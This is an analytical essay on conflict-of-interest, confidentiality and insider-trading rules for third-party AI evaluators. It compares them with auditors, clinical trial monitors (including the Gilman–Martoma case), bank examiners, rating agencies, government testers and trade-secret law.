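For an AI developer, the biggest gap in Rule 2-01 is that no specific clause bans auditors from owning shares in a client's rivals or suppliers. The rule does cover shares in some companies tied to the client by ownership. For example, an auditor of OpenAI could not own Microsoft shares if Microsoft's stake gave it significant influence over OpenAI and was material to Microsoft. This provision would not cover a chipmaker whose only tie to OpenAI is selling it chips. The general test of impartiality might disqualify an auditor with a fortune in a rival's shares, but probably not one with a few thousand dollars' worth.

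This gap is more serious for evaluators than for auditors. An auditor mostly learns about one company's finances, and much of that becomes public when the company reports its results. An evaluator may learn something about AI progress that affects a dozen listed companies, and it may stay secret for years. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment may also stay secret that long. If evaluators copied the auditors' ban word for word, their staff couldn't buy the developer's shares but could still buy shares in the other companies that such evidence affects most directly.

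Clients normally pay their auditors, although critics of AI evaluation often treat such payment as disqualifying. Rule 2-01 lets the client pay but forbids fees that depend on the result. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years according to Stanciuc, is therefore not unusual in having the client pay. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code might also be allowed, because the rule exempts an auditor who is just an ordinary customer of the client, though it does not exempt a joint business venture. Payment mainly creates a problem of bias, and a firm with a large contract to lose has an extra reason to stop its staff from trading on what they learn.

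Still, auditing is a poor model for paying evaluators if a better one is available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that make AI auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, though they did not necessarily endorse every proposal.

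A dishonest auditor can also lose her licence, and with it her profession. The SEC recognises only accountants who are in good standing where they practise, and it automatically suspends an accountant convicted of a felony from practising before it. An AI evaluator needs no licence, so if METR dismissed her for trading, she could go straight to work for a developer. For now, the closest substitute for losing a licence is a developer refusing to give her access again. Relying on this is dangerous, because a developer could just as easily refuse access to an evaluator whose report it disliked.

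### METR under an accountant's test

In September 2026 Gyges argued that METR would probably fail an accountant's independence test because its staff have friends at AI companies. Gyges wrote that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and that it would also matter whether her managers had such a history. Gyges also objected to METR's free use of AI models, which would otherwise cost it a lot of money, and to its funding. METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that the money was meant for METR all along but conceded that this is impossible to prove.

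Rule 2-01's lists do not mention friends or former partners, so this part of the argument depends on the general test of impartiality. The SEC has applied that test to personal relationships. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges that involved one audit partner who had become too friendly with a client's finance chief and another who had a romantic relationship with a different client's chief accounting officer. Gyges is therefore right that close personal ties can disqualify an auditor. A shared outlook is different from a personal tie, and none of the rule's specific bans covers a belief or membership of a movement. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members have long worried about AI.

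METR takes no money from AI companies, whereas every audit firm takes fees from the companies it audits. METR also disclosed the social ties itself. One staff member's friendship with someone at the developer would not disqualify everybody at METR, because it could choose a team and supervisors with no close ties to that developer.

This answers the claim that METR as a whole is disqualified, but it is a weaker answer to the rest. METR told the press it has about 35 employees, so it may struggle to find enough people without close ties, especially among its managers. It also benefits from free use of models from the companies it evaluates, even though it uses them only for its work. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would settle much of the argument about bias inexpensively. To prevent trades, METR would still need a restricted list like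 Coefficient Giving's and someone to check staff accounts against it.

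## How clinical trial monitors are bound to secrecy

Clinical trials rely more on limiting who knows the results than on limiting what those people may own, as auditing rules do. While a trial is running, often only a data monitoring committee, which is a small group of outside experts, and the statistician who prepares its reports can see whether the drug works. Even the sponsor, the company running the trial, doesn't know. What the committee knows could move the sponsor's share price by 40% in a day, so committee members face much the same temptation as an AI evaluator with test results for an unreleased model.

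### From patients' data to a recommendation

Somebody has to look at a trial's results before it ends, in case the drug is killing people or works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. But doctors who knew the early results might treat or recruit patients differently, and the sponsor might alter the trial to favour its drug. Since the 1960s, some trials have therefore had a committee of outsiders review the early results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may be sold, describes how these committees should work in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

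Suppose 1,000 people with heart disease join a trial. Half get a new drug and half a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. Halfway through, 60 of them have had a heart attack. An independent statistician, who knows who received what, finds that 20 of the 60 were on the drug and 40 on the placebo. Her report has an open part, which covers matters such as recruitment and dropouts for the whole trial, and a closed part, which compares the two groups.

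The committee then meets. The sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors can attend an open session, but only the members and the statistician stay for the closed session, where they discuss how the treatment groups compare. Without that comparison, a sponsor who knew that there had been 60 heart attacks across all the groups could not tell whether the drug halved the risk, doubled it or made no difference. Afterwards the committee recommends continuing, changing, suspending or stopping the trial, and the sponsor makes the final decision. The recommendation is usually to continue, and the report can be a single sentence. If the committee wants a change, it should reveal only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide.

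The committee's recommendation still reveals something about the interim results. If the committee has met and the trial continues, those results were probably neither disastrous nor overwhelmingly good. The FDA's earlier guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), also warns that someone who knows the interim results may reveal them through facial expressions or body language.

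### The FDA's guidance and the committee's charter

The 2024 document is a draft that would replace the 2006 guidance. It was not final at the end of July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. Both versions consist mostly of recommendations. FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, but the draft strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious harm.

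The two versions largely agree on confidentiality. Only the committee and the statisticians who work for it should normally see results by treatment arm. The draft treats data as unblinded even when "drug" and "placebo" are replaced with "A" and "B". The 2006 version says the closed reports should stay with the committee until the trial is over and the sponsor and doctors learn which treatment each patient received.

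The FDA also noted in 2006 that an independent committee may protect the sponsor from "securities issues" by keeping the sponsor blind to the results. An executive who doesn't know how the trial is going can't trade on it, and nobody can plausibly accuse her of it. AI evaluation lacks this benefit because the developer's staff already know most of what an evaluator sees, so each evaluator adds to the number of insiders.

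The draft's rules on money are stricter than the old ones. In 2006 the FDA recommended that members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, apart from their pay for serving on the committee. The draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors, which AEF-1's rule on who may control an evaluator does not cover. Under both versions, sponsors should also look for any financial interest that the trial's outcome could substantially affect. That wording could cover shares in a supplier, because it applies to any investment the result could substantially affect, whoever issued the shares. Apollo's published rule would not cover them. However, the FDA leaves sponsors to assess such conflicts rather than banning them outright.

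A charter turns these general recommendations into procedures for one trial. Under the draft, every member should agree to it before anyone analyses interim data, and ideally before the first patient joins. It should specify who may attend each session, who writes the reports, where they are stored and who else may see them. It should also describe how the sponsor will check members for conflicts, including service on committees for competing drugs. The FDA can ask to see the charter in advance. Separate written agreements can make secrecy a contractual duty. The FDA's list of minimum contents for a charter does not include a ban on trading or on talking to investors.

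### Sidney Gilman and Mathew Martoma

Between 2006 and 2008 the drug companies Elan and Wyeth tested bapineuzumab, a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in a mid-stage trial. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored the patients' safety. In the summer of 2006 Mathew Martoma joined CR Intrinsic, part of the hedge fund group SAC Capital, where he chose investments. Soon afterward he started using expert networks, firms that arrange paid conversations between investors and specialists, to look for doctors involved in the trial.

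Gilman charged about $1,000 an hour. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* of March 2013 counts 59 consultations with people at CR Intrinsic and SAC, 42 of them with Martoma, for which Gilman earned about $108,000. Martoma arranged a call after every committee meeting to be among the first to know about any side effect that might end the trial. When one meeting was delayed, Gilman suggested postponing their call "until there is more to discuss". He also emailed Martoma confidential figures on how many patients had dropped out, in a message labelled "For Your Eyes Only". The email repeated arithmetic errors from one of Elan's slides, so the figures almost certainly came from there.

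The safety data were mostly reassuring. Martoma bought shares in both companies and recommended them to SAC's owner, Steven Cohen, although two analysts at CR Intrinsic repeatedly argued against the investment. By the spring of 2008 SAC held about $700 million of the two companies' securities. In June Elan and Wyeth announced encouraging headline results, and Elan's shares rose by more than 10%. The companies planned to release the full results at a medical conference on 29 July, and they chose Gilman to present them.

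On 15 July Gilman first saw the drug's efficacy results, which were disappointing. Two days later Elan emailed him the slides, marked "Confidential, Do Not Distribute". That afternoon he talked to Martoma for an hour and 45 minutes, then sent him the encrypted file and the password. That Saturday Martoma flew to Detroit and back to go through the results in Gilman's office, according to *SAC Capital Portfolio Manager Mathew Martoma Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. On Sunday Martoma spoke to Cohen for about 20 minutes.

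SAC began selling on Monday 21 July. By the time Gilman gave his talk, it had sold all its Elan shares and almost all its Wyeth shares. It had also sold both companies short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The next day Elan's shares fell by 42% and Wyeth's by 12%. SAC gained about $275 million, including roughly $195 million in avoided losses. That was about $2,500 for every dollar Gilman had earned from the consultations. Martoma received a bonus of $9.3 million that year.

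Gilman, who was 80 by the time of the complaint, settled with the SEC and agreed to pay about $234,000, including interest. He cooperated with the authorities in return for a promise not to prosecute him, according to HSF Kramer's *US SEC's record setting $276 million insider trading case* (2012). He also retired from the university. A jury convicted Martoma in February 2014, and in September a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison and ordered him to forfeit the $9.3 million. A divided appeals court upheld the conviction and did so again in an amended ruling in June 2018, according to Herrick's *Second Circuit Amends Martoma Insider Trading Decision* (2018).

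CR Intrinsic's settlement with the SEC required it to hand over about $275 million in gains, $52 million in interest and a penalty of another $275 million. SAC's management companies also pleaded guilty to criminal charges covering this and other insider trading, but prosecutors never charged Cohen. The civil and criminal cases cost about $1.8 billion in total.

### Why the safeguards failed

According to the SEC, Gilman's contract with Elan required him to keep what he learned secret (a duty of confidentiality) and to use it only for Elan's benefit (a duty of non-use). The committee's guidelines also required strict confidentiality. The expert network trained him in securities law, reminded him repeatedly not to share nonpublic information, and listed bapineuzumab among the topics he could not discuss.

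All these safeguards depended on Gilman's honesty. He and Martoma got around the network's list by giving the network false topics for their calls, such as Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis. The network knew when the two men talked, and Elan knew when the committee met. Anyone who compared the dates might have noticed that calls kept coming within hours of meetings, but neither organisation had an obvious reason to share its records.

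A ban on owning Elan shares would have made no difference, because Gilman was paid in fees. A ban on paid work for investors could have stopped him much earlier. He would have broken it with his first call, whatever he said, and Elan could have enforced it by asking expert networks whether he worked for them. The FDA's advice on conflicts of interest does not specifically mention this kind of work. Such a ban looks at least as important for AI evaluators as a ban on owning shares, because almost any technology investor would be interested in their views on unreleased models.

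Keeping Gilman ignorant was the safeguard that worked best. The committee received only safety data, so for more than a year he could not tell Martoma whether the drug helped patients. That protection ended when he took on a second role presenting the results. The FDA's 2006 guidance already recommended that committee members take no other part in running a trial. Presenting the results may not count as running it, but Gilman's other work for Elan fits the guidance badly. He had consulted for the company since 2003, and it paid him about $79,000 for advice on bapineuzumab in 2007 and 2008.

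However, a committee that sees only side effects can't judge whether the benefits outweigh them, so the FDA's draft says it should also see how well the drug works. But a chairman who saw those results could have told Martoma sooner that they were disappointing. AI evaluators face the same trade-off, because an evaluator who sees only a narrow part of a developer's work has less inside information to sell but may also miss a danger.

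Elan could have reduced the risk by telling people the results closer to the public announcement. Gilman learned them two weeks before the public did. Joel Ross, a doctor who treated patients in the trial and also consulted for Martoma, learned them at a dinner the evening before the announcement. Ross met Martoma in a hotel lobby that night and was surprised that Martoma already seemed to know them.

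### How often trial results leak

Gilman's leak was not the only one. In 2005 the *Seattle Times* reported 26 cases in which doctors had leaked confidential details of ongoing drug research to investment firms. Yves Benhamou, a French doctor who helped oversee a hepatitis C trial, told a hedge fund manager about the trial's problems before they were public, and the manager's funds avoided about $30 million in losses. Nobody knows how many leaks go undetected, so researchers have looked for signs of them in share prices.

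The best-known study is *Company Stock Prices Before and After Public Announcements Related to Oncology Drugs* (Rothenstein and colleagues, 2011). It covered 59 late-stage trials of cancer drugs between 2000 and 2009, of which 23 succeeded and 36 failed. Over the 120 trading days before the announcement, share prices rose by an average of 13.7% for companies about to report a success and fell by 0.7% for those about to report a failure. A gap this large could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.09). Over the last 60 days, prices rose by 9.4% before successes and fell by 4.5% before failures, which is less likely to be chance (p = 0.03). But the researchers chose the 60-day period only after seeing the data, so this result is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be.

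Leaks could explain the gap, but investors may also have made good guesses from earlier trials, conference talks and the views of independent doctors. Company size is another possible explanation, as Adam Feuerstein and Mark Ratain pointed out in an editorial on the study. None of the 21 trials by companies worth less than $300 million succeeded, compared with 21 of the 27 by companies worth more than $1 billion. Comparing successes with failures therefore largely means comparing big companies with tiny ones, whose shares may have been moving differently anyway. Even if information did leak, we can't tell from the prices who leaked it. Once a trial ends, the sponsor's own staff may know the result for weeks before they announce it.

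The study also looked at 50 FDA decisions on cancer drugs and found no significant difference between share prices before approvals and before rejections. This may be because the agency keeps secrets better, but only nine of the decisions were rejections, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Later research has not settled the matter. Hwang (2013), in *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds*, studied announcements about 24 drugs from large companies between 2011 and 2013. After adjusting for the wider market, he found a median share-price rise of only 0.8% on the day of a positive announcement and a fall of 2% on the day of a negative one. The changes were probably small because one drug matters little to a company that sells dozens, though the news might already have leaked into the price. In a much larger study, Singh and colleagues (2022) found that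 the type of company affected the market's reaction more than any other factor they examined, including whether the trial succeeded.

A leak can also fail to show up in share prices. SAC's sales made up more than 20% of all trading in Elan's securities in the week before the announcement, yet the price fell only from about $35 to $33.75. A study that looked for a fall of several per cent would probably not have detected this leak, the largest known from a clinical trial. Such studies therefore can't establish that leaks are rare, and the 2011 result is suggestive at best. It is too early to try the same method on AI evaluations, since Anthropic has been listed for less than three weeks.

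### What carries over to AI evaluation

Secrecy protects a trial's result as well as the sponsor's business, so committee members have both scientific and legal reasons to stay silent.

AI evaluators have the same reason to keep their test questions from developers. Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, said that Martoma had "bought the answer sheet before the exam". An AI developer could literally get the answers to a test before its model takes it.

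But this reason covers only the evaluator's own secrets, not a developer's spending plans. Even in medicine, the scientific motive for secrecy doesn't rule out every leak. Gilman gave his tips to an investor, not to the doctors treating patients, and nothing in the SEC's complaint suggests that the tips distorted the trial, so he could have told himself that he was harming nobody's research.

Evaluation organisations could copy the closed session by showing the sensitive results to a few people and telling their colleagues only the conclusion. METR's silos already work similarly. The committee's one-sentence reports would be harder to copy. A sponsor can act on an unexplained recommendation because it trusts the committee it appointed, and everyone else can examine the full data later. Readers of an AI evaluation may never get the full data, so they need the evaluator to explain its conclusion.

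The biggest difference between trial monitors and AI evaluators is how long their secrets last. Gilman's information was worthless to an investor by the close of trading on 30 July 2008, because it was public. Not every trial is published promptly, but committee members normally know when their information will become public. A training method may never become public, and an AI evaluator who knows it may be unable to tell whether it is still secret, since a rival that discovers the same method has no reason to announce it. A contract could bar the evaluator from using the information until it becomes public, and let the evaluator ask the developer in writing whether a particular fact is still secret.

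## Rules for bank examiners, rating agencies and government testers

Bank examiners may spend years inside one large bank, whereas a data monitoring committee meets a few times a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators and cited banking as a precedent because regulators' "supervisors" sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, but a bank can't send the government's examiners home. Criminal statutes and federal regulations also limit examiners' private gain by restricting what they may own, borrow and reveal, and where they may work next. Nothing similar covers an evaluator at Anthropic.

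### Bank examiners

The Federal Reserve Board forbids its employees, their spouses and their minor children to own shares or debt in any bank or bank affiliate, with exceptions such as diversified funds. The regional Reserve Banks, which employ many of the examiners, have similar rules. These bans cover the whole industry, unlike the rules for auditors, who may buy shares in a client's rival. A similar ban for AI evaluators would cover every leading developer, but it would cover chipmakers and cloud providers only if it named them separately.

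Under 18 U.S.C. 213, an examiner commits a crime if she accepts a loan or gift from a bank she examines. The law exempts credit cards and the mortgage on her own home, provided she gets the same terms as other customers.

Examiners' findings, including the score from 1 to 5 that they give each bank, are confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve treats its findings as its own property even in the bank's own files, so a bank may not publish its score without permission. In AI evaluation, the developer owns most of the secrets and can waive its rights. Under the misappropriation theory of insider trading, a source that agrees to a trade has not been deceived. A developer could therefore reward a lenient evaluator by letting her use what she knows to invest in a supplier, a permission that a bank has no power to give an examiner.

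These rules have not stopped every examiner. Robert Brian Thompson, a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used confidential supervisory information to make 69 trades in seven financial companies between 2020 and 2024. He made about $770,000 and pleaded guilty in November 2024. He also lied about his investments on the forms meant to reveal prohibited shares. PwC had already found that staff who break such a ban may not report it.

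Senior examiners must also wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking paid work with a bank they oversaw. Congress added this rule in 2004, after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank went to work there. It applies to anyone who had continuing, broad responsibility for the bank during at least two months of their last year as an examiner. Regulators can fine examiners who break the rule and remove them from the new job, whereas the auditors' cooling-off period penalises the audit firm.

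The rule does not stop an examiner from joining another bank. In 2014 Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, where he advised a bank he had once examined. A former colleague, Jason Gross, sent him confidential documents from the regulator, and Bansal used them in that work. Both men pleaded guilty in 2015 to stealing government property. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's banking regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

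### Rating agencies and the unpublished verdict

Unlike bank examiners, who keep their verdicts secret, rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P publish theirs. The agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, partly from forecasts and plans that investors haven't seen. METR likewise publishes conclusions based partly on evidence that its readers cannot check.

*Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies* (SEC, 2007) set rules on inside information and conflicts of interest for rating agencies registered with the SEC. Rule 17g-4 requires each agency to establish, maintain and enforce written procedures to prevent misuse of inside information. According to the SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request*, these procedures must address leaks of material nonpublic information obtained through rating work, trading on that information by anyone within the agency, and leaks of a pending rating.

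The duty falls on the rating agency, so the SEC can penalise it for weak procedures without proving that anybody traded. The second part of the rule, titled *Prevention of misuse of material nonpublic information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers "purchasing, selling, or otherwise benefiting". The Code defines a person within the agency to include the agency itself, as well as its directors and employees. If evaluators adopted this definition, an evaluation organisation could not invest its own reserves based on a developer's secrets.

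Unpublished ratings need their own protection because they come from the agency, not its clients. A downgrade can move prices even if every fact behind it is public, since some funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade. Procedures that protected only clients' information might leave staff free to tell a friend about a downgrade the day before it is published.

Similarly, if an AI evaluator such as METR tests a publicly available model, its confidentiality agreement with the developer might not cover its conclusion. The law would then protect the conclusion mainly as METR's own property, as in *Carpenter*. A rule like the third part of 17g-4 would make METR responsible for controlling who sees a draft, whatever evidence the draft contains.

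Evaluators shouldn't copy the rule word for word, because its third part bans leaking a pending rating but doesn't mention trading on it. This gap matters little at a rating agency, where an analyst who knows about a downgrade usually also knows secrets that the second part bans trading on. An evaluator who has tested only a public model may know no such secrets, so a rule for evaluators should expressly ban trading on a pending verdict.

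European law on rating agencies treats a rating as inside information until publication and requires a list of the people who have access to it. The agency must also inform the rated company at least one full working day before it publishes. METR gave developers a week with the near-final draft of its *Frontier Risk Report*. Complicated technical findings may need a week of checking, but a longer review gives more people more time to trade on them. An access list would at least show investigators who had access to the findings.

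American rules also bar a rating agency from rating a company if an analyst who helped determine the rating directly owns the company's securities. If an analyst goes to work for a company she rated, the agency must review the ratings she worked on during the previous year and correct any that a conflict of interest influenced. METR voluntarily did something similar for the researcher who had received an offer from Anthropic.

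### Government testers in the United States

The American government's AI testers work at CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

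CAISI's employees must follow federal ethics rules that go well beyond insider-trading law. Section 2635.703 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) forbids federal employees to use nonpublic information in a financial transaction. They also may not let anyone use it improperly to further their own or another person's private interests, whether by giving advice or by knowingly leaking it. The rule applies even if the information isn't important to investors, and it doesn't require proof that the employee deceived the information's owner. A tester would break the rule by telling a friend to abandon a start-up because an unreleased model would make the company's product pointless.

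The rule covers anything a government tester learned through her job and should know is not public. That may now include a lot of test results, because the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The government can discipline or dismiss an employee who breaks the rule, but a breach is not a crime in itself, and the rule stops applying to her when she leaves. For securities trading, the STOCK Act of 2012 states that federal employees owe the government and the public a duty of trust over inside information from their jobs. It is uncertain whether private evaluators owe a similar duty.

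Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal conflict-of-interest statute, a federal employee may not work personally and substantially on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances or those of her spouse or minor child. The ban also applies if the matter would affect a company with which she is negotiating a job. Under this statute, a tester discussing a job with the developer would normally have to step aside, but AEF-1's checklist has no item on such talks.

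The statute can also cover shares in a supplier. Exemptions have long allowed employees to own up to $15,000 of listed shares in a company directly involved in their work, and up to $25,000 in other companies that the work affects. A tester with $60,000 in a chipmaker might therefore have to step aside, sell some shares or seek a waiver. But it would often be hard to show that one model's test results would directly and predictably affect a chipmaker's finances, as the statute requires. Even when the statute doesn't apply, Section 2635.703 bans her from using the results to trade, however small her holding is.

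Such conflict rules can make it expensive for someone from an AI company to take a government post. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but replaced him during onboarding, The Daily Signal reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock for the job.

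### Britain and the European Union

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants. The Civil Service Code forbids them to use information from their official duties to further their own or other people's private interests. Like the American rule, this covers bets and business advice as well as shares. The Civil Service Management Code lets officials invest freely unless their work requires limits, but they may not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. They must also declare any holdings, their own or their immediate family's, that they could use their position to benefit. After they leave, the government can ask them to wait up to two years before taking certain jobs.

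Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model would fall under this article. It is less clear whether the article covers evaluators hired by a developer, because they might not count as involved in applying the act.

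Article 78 requires people to keep information confidential but does not expressly forbid them from using what they learn. An expert who kept a launch date secret but bet on it would not obviously have broken the article. If she bought listed shares instead, the EU's market-abuse law would cover her. Permanent Commission officials are also bound by staff regulations, which restrict their financial interests and let the Commission forbid some jobs for two years after they leave. An outside expert's other duties would depend largely on her contract.

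### The same duty for contractors

A government can restrict how people it does not employ use privileged information. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory under a contract with the US Department of Energy. Berkeley Lab's *Use of Privileged Information* (2021) bans all lab employees from using privileged information for personal financial gain. The policy cites a clause in the lab's contract and a federal rule for the department's contractors.

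The policy defines privileged information as anything a person knows through the laboratory that is not available to the public. Its examples are close to what an embedded evaluator learns, and include unpublished scientific and technological developments, expected needs for materials, and the names of chosen suppliers before an official announcement. An evaluator who knew that a developer was about to order far more optical equipment would have the second kind of information. If she also knew which company would get the order, she would have the third. Employees who break the rule risk discipline and prosecution.

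METR is based in the same city, and a developer could use nearly the same wording in its contract with METR. The policy is about a page long and covers a supplier's shares without relying on a theory of shadow trading.

### What *Blaszczak* leaves unprotected

Federal fraud law does not protect all confidential government information equally. David Blaszczak, a former employee of the agency that runs Medicare, became a consultant to hedge funds. Prosecutors said an insider at the agency told him about planned cuts in payments for cancer treatment and kidney dialysis. Partners at the hedge fund Deerfield used his tips to bet against companies that would lose money from the cuts.

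A jury acquitted the defendants of ordinary securities fraud, which required proof that the insider had received a personal benefit, but convicted them under other laws, including those on wire fraud and theft of government property. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a divided federal appeals court in New York overturned those convictions. It held that the agency's confidential plans were neither its property nor a "thing of value" under these laws, because its interest in them was regulatory rather than commercial.

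The case against an AI tester who sold a secret would therefore depend heavily on whose secret it was. A developer's training data is commercial property even when a government tester has a copy. An unannounced government decision to restrict a model looks much more like Medicare's payment plans. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty under the same theft statute, but prosecutors in New York might find such a case harder to bring today. They could still use the STOCK Act's duty of trust or the derivatives law on federal employees' bets. In a tipping case under securities law, however, they would have to prove a personal benefit.

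### A private evaluator doing the same work

Suppose a CAISI tester and a METR researcher study the same unreleased model. If either bets on its launch date, derivatives law may apply, but prosecutors would have to prove deception by the METR researcher and not by the CAISI tester. If the CAISI tester uses what they learned to advise a friend's start-up, they break a published federal rule. Whether the METR researcher breaks any rule by doing the same depends on her contract, her employer's policies and trade-secret law.

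If the developer offered jobs to both the CAISI tester and the METR researcher, the tester could commit a crime by continuing the evaluation while she negotiated. No equivalent statute covers the researcher, who also has no statutory duty to declare a large holding in a chipmaker. No federal rule makes her wait a year before joining the developer, as a senior bank examiner must before joining a bank she oversaw. Unlike a registered rating agency, METR has no statutory duty to control who learns its conclusions before publication.

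Governments have given private evaluators more advice about how to test models than about what they may do with the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper covers how third-party evaluators should choose, run and debug tests, but has no section on confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

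In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of AI legislation. A law that gave private evaluators employee-like access could also give them the duty of non-use that Berkeley Lab's employees already have.

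## Founding a company or joining a rival

A duty of non-use is fairly easy to apply to a trade or a bet, because investigators can compare the date of the purchase with what the buyer knew. It is much harder to apply when an evaluator leaves to found a company or join a rival developer, because she will draw on everything she knows, including what she learned from confidential records. American law lets her use her own skill but not a developer's secrets, and tries to separate the two. In California, where METR, Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, it is almost impossible to stop her from taking the job.

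### What trade-secret law protects

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue people who misuse it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A training method or a plan to order chips could qualify. The protection has no fixed term, but it ends if the secret becomes public. A rival that works out the same method on its own may use it.

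An evaluator can break the act without stealing anything. The U.S. Code (2021) defines misappropriation to include using a secret without the owner's consent after learning it under a duty to keep it confidential or to limit its use. Either duty is enough, so the doubt the Cuban case raised about bare promises of secrecy doesn't apply here. Even an evaluator whose contract mentions only confidentiality is not allowed to build a product on a developer's training method.

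Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section, a court can order an evaluator who misuses a trade secret to stop. It can also make her pay for the owner's losses and her own unjust gains, or pay a reasonable royalty instead. If she acted willfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misuse or should have discovered it. The law also applies abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, so it would cover an American evaluator working in London.

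Theft of trade secrets is also a crime, but the thief must know that the theft will injure the owner and benefit someone else (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The clearest cases involve copied files. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber soon bought. Uber settled with Waymo in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in 2020 and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

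### Skill, memory and residuals clauses

People who change jobs may use the general skill and knowledge they gained in the old job, even if their former employer paid for it. Courts decide case by case what counts as general. They consider how specialised the information is, whether others in the industry know it, how much the employee contributed to it and whether she took any documents. They are also reluctant to protect information so bound up with her experience that she could not get a comparable job without using it.

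This line may be somewhat easier to draw for evaluators than for a developer's own engineers. An engineer who helped invent a training method can say it grew out of her own expertise, but an evaluator has usually only read about it. The evaluator's expertise is in testing, and she probably had much of it before she arrived.

Information that someone remembers from a job can still be a trade secret rather than part of their skill. Robert Martin, a pension analyst in Ohio, set up a competing firm and won about 15 of his old employer's clients, working from memory rather than a list. In 2008 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that a memorised client list can be a trade secret just as a written one can.

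A residuals clause in a contract lets the recipient use whatever confidential information stays in unaided memory, usually on condition that nobody memorised it deliberately. The federal act applies only to use without consent, so the clause removes liability for whatever it covers. Large technology companies and investors like these clauses because their staff hear many firms' plans and can't prove where each idea came from. An evaluation organisation that works with several developers has the same difficulty.

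But an ordinary residuals clause would serve an AI developer badly. An evaluator who reads that an expensive method failed will remember it without trying, and the clause would let her take that knowledge to a rival. It might even let her trade on it. If the developer has agreed that she may use remembered information for any purpose, it is hard to argue that she deceived the developer by buying a supplier's shares. A safer clause would list what she may keep, such as ways of designing tests and general lessons about how models fail, and exclude training methods, business plans and results from unreleased models. The contract terms that developers and evaluators have published include no residuals clause, but the full contracts are private.

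### From a copied recipe to better judgment

Suppose an evaluator spends four months inside one developer and then joins a rival's training team. In her first week she writes out the training recipe for the developer's newest model, including the mix of data, its order and the settings that halved the computing power needed. This is misappropriation whether she copied the recipe or remembered it, and the rival is liable too if it knows or should know where the recipe came from. The developer would have a reasonable chance of proving it, because the rival's records would show a complete method with no experiments leading up to it.

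Suppose she reveals no recipe, but she knows that the developer spent $20 million and three months on method A before giving up and succeeding with method B. The rival is about to choose between the same two methods. It thinks that only one will work but has no idea which, and each would take $20 million and three months to try. If she suggests starting with B, she saves the rival an average of $10 million and six weeks, because without her it would choose wrongly half the time.

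Lawyers call this negative know-how. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, says that long and expensive research showing that a process won't work can be a trade secret. If a court valued her advice at $10 million and found that she had acted willfully and maliciously, total damages could reach $30 million. But the developer would struggle to prove that she gave the advice, because the only evidence would be that the rival never ran an experiment. Even an honest evaluator would have trouble if a colleague proposed method A, because she could neither object nor sincerely support it, and the team might infer from her silence that it doesn't work.

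Finally, suppose testing models from several developers has taught her that they handle short tasks well but lose track of long projects and repeat work they have already done. She founds a company that sells training exercises to fix this. Anybody who had tested public models for long enough could have noticed the weakness, so a court would probably treat it as general knowledge. But a secret could still influence her choice of business. If she had seen that an unreleased model no longer had the weakness, she would know not to found that company, and nobody would learn why.

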